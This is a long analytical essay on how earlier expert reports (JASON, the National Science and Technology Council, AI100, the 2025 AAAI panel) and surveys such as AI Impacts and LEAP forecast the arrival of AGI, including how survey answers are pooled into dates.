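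JASON described several exceptions at the time. In *transfer learning*, a developer trains a network on many photographs, freezes the layers that detect visual features, and retrains only the last layers on a few pictures of something else. This works because feature detectors are roughly independent of the domain. DeepMind had also applied one learning algorithm to 43 Atari video games and surpassed human players at about half of them, although the program had to learn each game afresh. The same methods were therefore already working across tasks within vision and within games, but nobody had a single trained system that worked across very different subjects.

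In June 2017, five months after JASON reported, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. By the end of 2022, the public was using ChatGPT for all kinds of subjects. The claim that progress is domain-specific is now false as a general description of AI, though it is closer to the truth for household robots.

### Decades of little headway

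The National Science and Technology Council wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had made little progress over many decades. Two earlier approaches to AI had indeed stalled. Interest in simple neural networks collapsed after 1969, when researchers understood that these networks could not learn some elementary logical functions. Expert systems spread through large companies in the 1980s, but research on them then dwindled.

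How well past failures predict future ones depends on why the attempts failed. JASON's own account of deep learning suggests that the reason may have been temporary. The basic constructs were in place by the 1980s, but most researchers did not adopt them until after 2010 because they lacked labelled data and sufficiently powerful hardware. A good method looked poor for more than twenty years, so decades of failure on small computers were weak evidence about what the same ideas would do on large ones.

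JASON understood that hardware limited which neural networks developers could train. Developers chose networks that they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. Doubling both the network and its data set would quadruple the computing required. JASON did not expect advances in chip manufacturing to remove this limit, since each new generation now brought about 20% more operations per unit of energy, compared with 180% in earlier decades. It looked instead to better chip designs and more efficient networks.

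Developers did get those improvements, but they also bought far more chips. The largest training runs now use at least a thousand times as many processors as JASON's typical case. JASON had noticed the beginning of this trend. It cited a report by the Chinese company Baidu that training speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, up to 128, and it found that a growing share of the leading research was possible only for large organisations. It did not connect this with the prospects for AGI.

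JASON also described a deep learning "dogma": use very large networks and very large data sets, build in few assumptions, and do not worry too much about why the result works. The group thought that the more dogmatic parts of this approach would gradually lose favour and that neural networks would become components of hybrid systems. It was partly right, because today's agents combine a model with search, software tools and other programs. But the model itself came from following the dogma much further than anyone had in 2016.

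### Labelled data and unreliable networks

In a labelled data set, each example comes with the right answer. A photograph of an animal, for instance, comes with the animal's name. People usually have to supply the answers, which is slow and expensive. JASON called the shortage of large labelled sets perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning in a new application. If every human skill required its own labelled set, a machine with all those skills would indeed be a long way off.

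The same report describes a way around this obstacle in a short passage on networks for speech and text. A developer can feed a network sentences one word at a time and use the next word as the desired output. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains the answers. Developers now train large language models on essentially this task. JASON added that the network's internal representation of the words could then be used to translate a sentence or answer questions about it. Yet when the group listed techniques that could replace labelled data "in special cases", it named reinforcement learning, transfer learning and autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input), but not next-word prediction.

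So labels turned out to be unnecessary for much of what people do with language. Language models still need data, though, and they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

JASON's other complaint about deep learning was that engineers could not guarantee how a network would behave. Its example was a photograph of a panda, which a network identified correctly with 57.7% confidence. Researchers calculated which tiny changes to the pixels would push the image towards "gibbon" and applied them. The picture still looked like a panda to people, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON thought the problem might be intrinsic. A network has millions or billions of parameters that nobody chose individually, so nobody can work out its response to every possible input.

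This is still largely true of language models. It matters a great deal to an army that wants to put a neural network in a weapon, which was JASON's main concern. It bears less directly on AGI, because people are unreliable too, and a machine could match them without being predictable.

Unreliability would hold back AGI most clearly on long tasks. If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot correct itself, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 37%. A system that can notice and repair its errors, as people do, is more likely to succeed. Today's agents often complete day-long software tasks, so their errors no longer rule out work of that length, but errors may still prevent them from completing much longer projects or work where mistakes are hard to detect.

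### Optimism about AI and about cars

The National Science and Technology Council noted that enthusiasts had often been wrong. It recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years, when it actually took forty. Early hopes for automatic translation were also far too optimistic, and the results had become usable only in the few years before the council wrote. The council warned against extrapolating from success at one task to a machine with much broader abilities.

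This was a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AGI was close, but a weaker reason to predict confidently that it was far off, because in the most recent surprises progress had been faster than expected. The council noted that the best program's error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%, and that the pace surprised experts. JASON described the successes of deep learning as "unforeseen". The field had been too optimistic about chess and too pessimistic about vision, which mainly showed that it was bad at forecasting. That is a reason to consider a wider range of dates for AGI, both earlier and later.

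The panels themselves repeated the old mistake of overoptimism when they wrote about self-driving cars. AI100 expected self-driving transport to be commonplace "soon". JASON wrote in its executive summary that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical, and that policy now limited them more than technology did.

In a later chapter that gives a very different impression, JASON warned that military self-driving vehicles would take at least a decade of challenging work, and that civilian ones were only now becoming acceptable in benign conditions. The difficulties it listed were snow, unmarked roads, old lane lines left after construction, careless children and windblown rubbish bins. A system might handle 80% of the job fairly soon, but the remaining 20% consisted of many unusual situations, and it had to get each one right.

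The council was more careful on this point. American drivers caused roughly one death per 100 million vehicle miles, and the council called matching that rate "a formidable challenge". Safety is also difficult to prove. Human drivers would average only a tenth of a death over ten million miles, so covering that distance without a fatality is very weak evidence that a test fleet is as safe as they are.

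Events in Arizona count strongly against JASON's summary. The state invited companies to test self-driving cars in 2015 and imposed few restrictions, so policy was hardly the obstacle there. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Driverless taxis have since spread to other American cities, but people still drive most cars. The later chapter, which predicted a decade of hard engineering, was the better forecast.

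These panels were therefore too optimistic about a specialised application that had already attracted heavy investment, and too pessimistic about general-purpose systems that hardly existed yet. In both cases they assumed that the trends of 2016 would continue at the same rate.

### One judgement or three

The three reports were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI100 was modelled on the AAAI panel of 2008–2009. Five members of its own panel had served on the earlier one, and so had four more people from its seven-member standing committee, including Horvitz. AAAI co-hosted one of the White House workshops, and three weeks later its president, Tom Dietterich, who had been at Asilomar, briefed JASON.

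The reports also cited one another. The National Science and Technology Council referred to the AAAI panel and AI100 as attempts to forecast the future of the field. Right after reporting no signs of a revolution in AGI, JASON quoted AI100's statement that no machine had long-term goals of its own or was likely to have them soon. It introduced this as the conclusion of "a consensus effort by a broad set of prominent AI researchers". The researchers were prominent, but they had been asked to imagine city life in 2030. A reader of JASON's report could easily mistake their remark for the result of a separate inquiry into AGI.

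The council's "consensus" is even harder to trace. Its report names no poll or document in which private-sector experts agreed on "at least decades", and the footnote to that sentence gives a range from 2030 to centuries away, which is too wide to be a consensus. Later the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Those researchers could hardly consider it "very unlikely" by 2036 unless they expected nearly all of that chance to fall between 2036 and 2040.

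Expert opinion was also less settled than the word "consensus" implies. Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 panel at Asilomar, reported that within about five years of that meeting, more AI researchers had come to see human-level AI as approaching. The council cited the panel but did not mention the shift he had since reported. It would have been more accurate to say that most of the experts it consulted thought AGI was decades away, but that a substantial minority did not. That would have given policymakers a reason to ask what the minority had noticed.

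### What will be settled in 2036

The council's forecast could still prove correct, even though some of the panels' premises were false. Events have refuted the claims that AI must advance one domain at a time and that deep learning generally needs labelled data, along with JASON's summary of the state of self-driving cars. But nobody has shown that any system available in December 2026 meets the council's definition of AGI, and about half of the forecast's 20 years remains.

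If AGI arrives in 2034, the council's forecast will have failed, although the council called this "very unlikely" rather than impossible. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, the council will have been right about the date, but partly for reasons that stopped applying before 2023.

The other two verdicts are harder to score. JASON reported no signs in early 2017 but didn't specify a period. AI100 thought machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" were unlikely in the near future, and its study looked ahead to 2030. Today's agents choose their own intermediate steps but not their final goals, so whether they would count is debatable. AI100's suggestion that superhuman robots are probably impossible has no date, so only building such a robot could refute it.

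The narrow systems of 2016, on which the council based its view, are no longer the ones that might become AGI. Anyone who now expects no AGI before 2036 therefore has to argue from the weaknesses of general-purpose models, such as their poor memory for new experience.

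## Why many AI researchers said in 2025 that scaling would not be enough

AI100's second report came out in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT. One of its standing questions was about the prospects for more general AI. Peter Stone, who chaired the study's standing committee, expected later panels to answer the same questions every five years, according to Brown University (2021).

The AI100 panel still classed every leading application as narrow, but in *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* it described progress on three related abilities. Systems were learning without human labels, some could learn to solve problems in many domains without extensive retraining for each, and some could adapt what they had learned on one task to another.

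JASON had mentioned next-word prediction only in passing, whereas AI100 gave it a central place. Its panel thought this training, combined with the transformer, was a promising route to more general systems. That judgment was sound and a clear improvement on the reports of 2016 and 2017.

The panel still described the new methods as "only early steps". It thought the main thing missing was common sense, meaning a vast stock of mostly unconscious knowledge, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to see analogies. It judged machines to be very far behind people in all three, and thought they might never catch up without a closer connection to the physical world. That suggestion looks weaker now, because language models have since picked up much everyday knowledge from text and images.

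The panel also discussed *continual learning*, in which a system is trained on a series of tasks, seeing each only once. Training on a new task can erase skills learned on earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic interference. Developers of large language models mostly avoided it by training on all subjects together. By 2025 researchers were raising the problem again, as an objection to the idea that such models could develop into AGI.

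### The 2025 panel and its survey

Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, recruited 24 researchers for the society's panel on the future of AI research. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls, and published 17 chapters in March 2025. AAAI wanted to cover the trends and open problems of the whole field, so one chapter was about AGI and others were about subjects such as hardware, sustainability and the role of universities.

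Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig, who had taken opposite positions on whether AGI already existed, both contributed to the AGI chapter. The field had no formal definition of AGI or agreed test for it, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community. Most of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia, and about a fifth were students. About three quarters of respondents (76%) thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

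Other answers have received less attention. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company developed. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that, when offered a choice of priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. These answers don't show when the respondents expected AGI, because someone could favour public control whether they expected it in five years or fifty.

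### How many people answered

Press reports generally gave the result as 76% of 475 researchers. Probably fewer than 475 answered the question, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The percentages in the chapter on AI agents are consistent with 167 answers, and those in the ethics chapter with 160. If a similar number answered on AGI, the 76% would represent between 120 and 130 people.

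That would still be enough to rule out chance in the sampling. The makeup of the sample is a bigger worry. Respondents chose to take the survey and then chose to answer on a theme, and people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to do both. Researchers at the companies that build the largest models were a small part of the sample. They know the most about what further scaling is achieving, but they also have a financial interest in believing that it works.

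### What 76% of them doubted

People who doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI can still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Suppose two respondents both give scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035, so both answer "unlikely" in the survey. The first thinks that, if scaling fails, there is a 40% chance that someone will find the missing ideas in time, which makes the total probability of AGI by 2035 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. The second puts the chance of finding those ideas at only 5%, which gives a total of 24%.

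"Current AI approaches" is ambiguous too. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* paraphrased it as adding computing power and data to current models. Respondents who read it that way could doubt that ever larger language models would be enough and still expect AGI soon from combining those models with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Developers were already working on that combination when the panel wrote, and AAAI's chapter on reasoning described research on "large reasoning models" as active. Respondents who counted that combination as a current approach and still answered "very unlikely" were much more sceptical.

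The ambiguity also makes it hard to judge whether the majority was right. The agents of 2026 combine a large model with reinforcement learning, search, software tools and stored notes. If a later version of these agents became an AGI, some people would say that scaling had worked, and others would credit what developers had added to the model.

Other survey answers suggest that many respondents wanted new model designs as well as bigger models. Among those who answered on factual accuracy, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important. About 60% disagreed that either factual accuracy or trustworthiness would soon be solved, though that question was not about when AGI would arrive.

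### From a doubtful method to a "dead end"

Some news coverage presented this doubt about one method as a judgement on the whole industry. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the judgement to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, combining the panel of 24 with the people who answered its survey. The headline of Landymore's Futurism article, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, ended with the words "Into a Dead End". RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) found nearly the opposite mood in the same survey.

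Calling scaling a "dead end" claims much more than the survey found. A respondent could believe that scaling alone will never produce AGI and still expect large models to be half of the system that eventually does, in which case the billions spent on them would not be wasted.

The 76% result also began to appear in arguments about when AGI will arrive. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* listed it as a further result of interest after forecasts from a different survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A reader who sees the two figures together can easily take the 76% as support for the 2047 date, although many of those who doubted scaling may have expected AGI well before then.

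### Why more scale might not help

The strongest reason for the majority's doubt is that models may lack some abilities because of how they work, and larger models would then lack them too. Larger models overcame GPT-2's trouble with counting, but if developers fix a model's parameters before release, the model cannot improve them while in use, no matter how many it has.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a given failure is built into neural networks. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi argued that they recognise statistical patterns without inherently understanding concepts, citing their failures at arithmetic that any schoolchild could do. Rossi thought that AGI, if ever achieved, would need neural networks combined with structured reasoning. Since then, language models have proved open conjectures in mathematics, so either this weakness in mathematics was not built in, or developers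 found a way around it without abandoning neural networks.

Many respondents thought human-level reasoning would require combining other techniques with *symbolic AI*, which applies explicit rules to explicit statements, as a theorem prover does. The survey asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said half or more, including 24.8% who said three-quarters or more. The other 38.2% said a quarter or less.

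The Decoder called this a strong consensus, which overstates a split of about 62 to 38. These respondents had chosen the reasoning theme, and 79% of them considered it relevant to their own research. It is also unclear what a percentage of symbolic techniques measures. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, neural networks wrote the proof and a purely symbolic program checked it. The neural networks used almost all of the computing power, but the symbolic program might account for half or more of the certainty that the proof is correct.

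AAAI's chapter on reasoning distinguished *sound* reasoning, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, from *plausible* reasoning, which may go wrong, and placed language models in the second group. Like JASON's complaint about unreliable networks, this limitation matters more for autonomous systems in dangerous jobs than for whether AI can reach human level. AAAI noted that reasoning with guarantees is hard for people and described the successes of formal methods as "decidedly superhuman". Only 37.4% of the respondents thought a process needed guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning at all.

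### What 2026 systems can do about the missing abilities

According to The Decoder, the panel saw shortcomings in long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. A year and nine months later, some of these abilities are much further along than others.

Planning has improved the most. In late 2024, according to AAAI's chapter on agents, researchers had not fully achieved robust systems capable of complex coordination and long-term reasoning. In the spring of 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reported that agents still failed in roughly one of three attempts. By October, Benaich (2026) described them in *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review, as doing valuable work in software and science. The best agents can now often finish day-long software tasks.

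Planning is easier in software, though, because an agent can run its program, see any errors within seconds and change course. Someone planning a clinical trial or a new factory may not discover a bad early decision for years. Success at day-long coding tasks is therefore good evidence that current systems can carry out plans, but much weaker evidence that they can manage projects with slow feedback.

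Continual learning is the most serious remaining gap. A new accountant gets better over several months by learning which clients send incomplete records and which shortcuts cause trouble later. An agent can write such lessons down and read them before each job, but its underlying skill stays the same unless developers train the model again. Frequent retraining on one firm's accounts might damage the model's other abilities, a problem AI100 described in 2021. Researchers had by then tried networks that learn to switch parts of themselves on and off to protect old skills.

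Current models learn quickly within a single session, as GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 showed. This weakens the complaint that language models can only repeat what they learned in training. But the test does not measure whether a model retains what it learned a month earlier, as an accountant must.

*Episodic memory* is memory for particular events, such as who objected to a proposal at Tuesday's meeting. AAAI's chapter on factual accuracy explains why language models are poor at it. They rebuild memories from bits of information spread across the network rather than looking them up in a fixed store. That works for facts that appear thousands of times in the training text, but yesterday's events do not appear there, which is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage.

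The usual remedy for the memory gap is *retrieval*, letting the model search stored documents or records of its own past work. AAAI warned that the results depend on the quality of the documents, and that a system searching the whole web can repeat satirical stories. The model's own records are a safer source, but it has to choose what to write down before it knows what will matter. Retrieval does not work the way human memory does, but it has made the memory gap a much smaller practical obstacle to many kinds of work.

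The complaint about causal reasoning rests on the difference between observing and intervening. People who carry umbrellas get wet more often than people who don't, but taking away their umbrellas would not keep them dry. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argued that a system that only reads text or watches video typically learns correlations, while one that acts can test its ideas about causes. It added that having a body is sufficient for such testing but not strictly necessary.

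That last point has become important because today's agents act constantly without bodies. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is doing a small controlled experiment. The environments in ARC-AGI-3 also require a system to find out what its actions do. These results show that current systems can discover causes when trials are easy to run and repeat. They provide little evidence about whether systems can identify causes that nobody can test by experiment, such as those of a recession, where the system has to rely on data others have collected.

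AI's progress in the physical world has been uneven. Stanford HAI found that robots still struggled in unstructured environments, but self-driving vehicles had reached mass deployment with promising early safety records. Some video generation models were beginning to learn how the physical world works, which could eventually help robots. AAAI's chapter identified no intrinsic obstacle to embodied agents with human-level performance and suggested that researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks.

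Whether robots' limitations count against AGI depends on the definition. "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks, so a machine could qualify under its definition without being able to do any. Robots' limitations matter more if common sense depends on physical experience, as AI100 suggested in 2021. In AAAI's survey, 75% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but only the 31% of respondents who had chosen that subject answered them.

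### After the panel

AAAI followed its report with public discussions. Rossi moderated one on AGI with Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, and AAAI's video of it appeared on the website AIhub in December 2025. The opinions in it are probably older, since UMBC, a university in Maryland, advertised a webinar with the same line-up for 16 June. A second video, on perceptions of AI and the reality, followed in January 2026, with Rodney Brooks, Thomas Dietterich, Peter Stone and Gary Marcus (Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*). Marcus, a prominent critic of the idea that scaling leads to AGI, had not been a member of the presidential panel.

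AI100 published its third report in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a member of the AAAI panel, chaired the 12 authors, who included Norvig. They concluded that scaling had driven the main advances in generative AI over the previous five years but was running into limits on data and computing power. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the frontier was shifting towards reasoning and towards giving models more computing time on each problem.

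Another argument, separate from the one about missing abilities, is that developers may be unable to keep scaling, whether or not scaling would work. Constantin (2026) writes in the *Stanford AI100 report* that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing for frontier models costs too much. The panel also found that AI was "not yet paying its way". If investors lost patience, growth in computing power could slow even while larger models were still improving. Cheaper chips or more efficient training would weaken this argument, but neither would enable a model to learn on the job.

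The panel expected smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time to drive the next phase of AI. It did not conclude that AI was about to slow down, although Constantin's article was headlined "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road". The panel noted that few people in 2021 had predicted where AI would be in 2026, and it expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the current pace continued.

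## How surveys turn expert opinion into dates

The 2025 AAAI survey asked about a method, so it produced no date. Other surveys ask when AI will equal or surpass people, and their best-known answer is 2047. AI Impacts, a research organisation, calculated that date from three numbers given by each of 1,714 AI researchers. When it put almost the same question to other researchers in different words, the result was 2116.

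### From three answers to a curve

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal. It asked them when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would exist, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They were to judge when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone would use them. HLMI is more demanding than AGI, because "every task" includes physical work and the machine must also be cheaper.

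*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) draws each respondent's timeline as a curve from three points. In the "fixed-probabilities" framing, half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. In the "fixed-years" framing, the other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimate a probability for each.

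The next step is to draw a smooth curve near the three points. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution:

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) · θ^k)] × ∫ s^(k−1) · e^(−s/θ) ds, with s running from 0 to t

F(t) is the probability that the event happens within t years. The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If a person's three points are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the squared error:

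(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That cuts the chance of a later arrival, or none, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Squared error hardly registers the change, because it looks only at the difference between the two probabilities. Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead, which penalises false near-certainty much more:

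−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

Neither this change nor a more flexible family of curves made much difference to Adamczewski's pooled results for all respondents, so the fitting step is a minor concern.

### From many curves to one date

To pool N curves, AI Impacts takes the average of their probabilities at each date:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline year is the one in which P(t) reaches 50%. It can differ a good deal from the date the middle respondent would give. Suppose three people, Ada, Boris and Chen, give answers that exactly fit the simplest kind of gamma curve (k = 1). Each person's curve is then F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until that person's probability reaches 50%. Ada's m is 15, Boris's is 20 and Chen's is 200.

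| Years from now | Ada | Boris | Chen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 29% | 3% | 23% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 7% | 39% |
| 30 | 75% | 65% | 10% | 50% |
| 40 | 84% | 75% | 13% | 57% |

The median of the three individual medians is 20 years, but the pooled curve takes 30 years to reach 50%. Chen's probabilities are so low that Ada and Boris have to be about 70% sure before the average reaches 50%. If Chen had answered "never", the pooled date would have moved to about 35 years. Some real respondents answered "never", and in 2023 AI Impacts recorded those answers as 100 million years.

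The pooled curve can also give an earlier date than the median answer. Among people who answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities framing in 2023, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while their pooled curve reached 50% after 17 years.

Pooling probabilities keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the result. When respondents estimated how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

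Another way to pool the answers is to take the median probability at each date instead of the average, which would reproduce Boris's curve and give 20 years. Adamczewski uses this rule but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. The geometric mean of the odds is a third option, and it gives more weight to extreme views. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. But the geometric mean can't be used if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. The choice among these rules depends on how far to trust people with extreme opinions, which can't be determined from the survey data.

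### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. This was a median of individual answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the pooled dates that AI Impacts publishes.

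The sample was also unusual. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, a small speciality whose members had chosen to work on general intelligence. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

AI Impacts and its collaborators avoided this problem by writing to people who had recently published research papers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of these surveys. In 2019 a separate group asked a similar population about an easier milestone, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). Machines reach that milestone when they do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

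| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task / every occupation | 2061 / 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task / every occupation | 2060 / 2164 |
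| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task / every occupation | 2047 / 2116 |

The 2019 survey set a clearly lower bar than the 2016 one but got almost the same date. Perhaps many respondents had a rough idea of "human-level AI" in mind and paid little attention to the exact definition. Researchers could instead have become more pessimistic between the two surveys, but that seems less likely.

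The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second shift looks like a real change of opinion among the kind of researchers who respond, rather than a result of AI Impacts widening the survey from two venues to six. In 2023, researchers from the two original venues gave nearly the same date as those from the added venues, and the questions were almost identical to those asked in 2022.

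AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". The 2047 figure that people still quote reflects what researchers thought in October 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model.

### Every task and every occupation

The second date in each AI Impacts row comes from a question about "full automation of labour". Respondents estimated when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

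AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Their answers differed widely even before anyone fitted a curve. The median respondent asked about tasks gave a 30% chance that machines would be able to do all of them within 20 years, while the median respondent asked about occupations gave a 2% chance that machines would be able to do all of those.

If the two questions describe the same event, the difference in answers is a *framing effect*, meaning that it comes from the wording. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came at the end of a series that asked respondents about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had them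 name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made automation seem harder.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added that "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. They also suspected that some people had estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines surpass them at everything. It also says that respondents may not have thought carefully.

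The disruption clause probably explains little of the 70-year difference, because respondents would have to consider a collapse of science very likely for it to add that much time. The word "occupation" seems to matter more, since the pattern also appears in the questions about single jobs. The pooled forecasts for automating surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the forecast for machines that could do every task, which is inconsistent if people mean the same thing by "could do" in each question.

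It is harder to say which date deserves more trust. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then projected when it would get there at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years implied by the task question than to the 93 implied by the occupation question. But this check is crude, because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before AI as a whole does. The later date may also reflect more careful answers, since the people who gave it had just considered four real jobs, while the others were facing the phrase "every task" for the first time.

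Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that mentioned either result. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both dates.

Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers that can't both be right. The spread of answers is more informative. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

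The forecast also depends, to a lesser extent, on whether the survey fixes the probabilities and asks for years or fixes the years and asks for probabilities. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and those given fixed years forecast it within 34. The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts doesn't know which framing is more accurate and weights them equally, so its 2047 date falls between forecasts of 2040 and 2057.

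Because of these effects, the surveys' estimates of when AI will match people are uncertain by several decades, and a larger sample would not reduce that uncertainty. The surveys are still reasonably good at detecting changes in expert opinion, because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same group of people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts, who include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists, answer new questions every month.

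*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that a group forecast can move just because different people are forecasting. The institute can check for this by keeping the same people in its survey. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about how much AI would affect society by 2040, and both groups raised their estimates.

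The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for AGI, which it collected between 20 April and 11 May. The definition has two parts:

- A commercially available system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
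- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article instead describes the milestone as AI that exceeds *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best surgeon or lawyer in the world is well above the 90th percentile, so a forecaster who had the footnote in mind would give a later date.

Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put it at 80%. Panelists then assumed that this would happen and gave dates for it. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

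The assumption makes the dates earlier than the experts' overall forecast would. If there is a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, the overall probability for 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It passes 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which would be in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two separate questions. The same arithmetic gives a 20% chance by 2039, which a government may find more useful than any of the medians.

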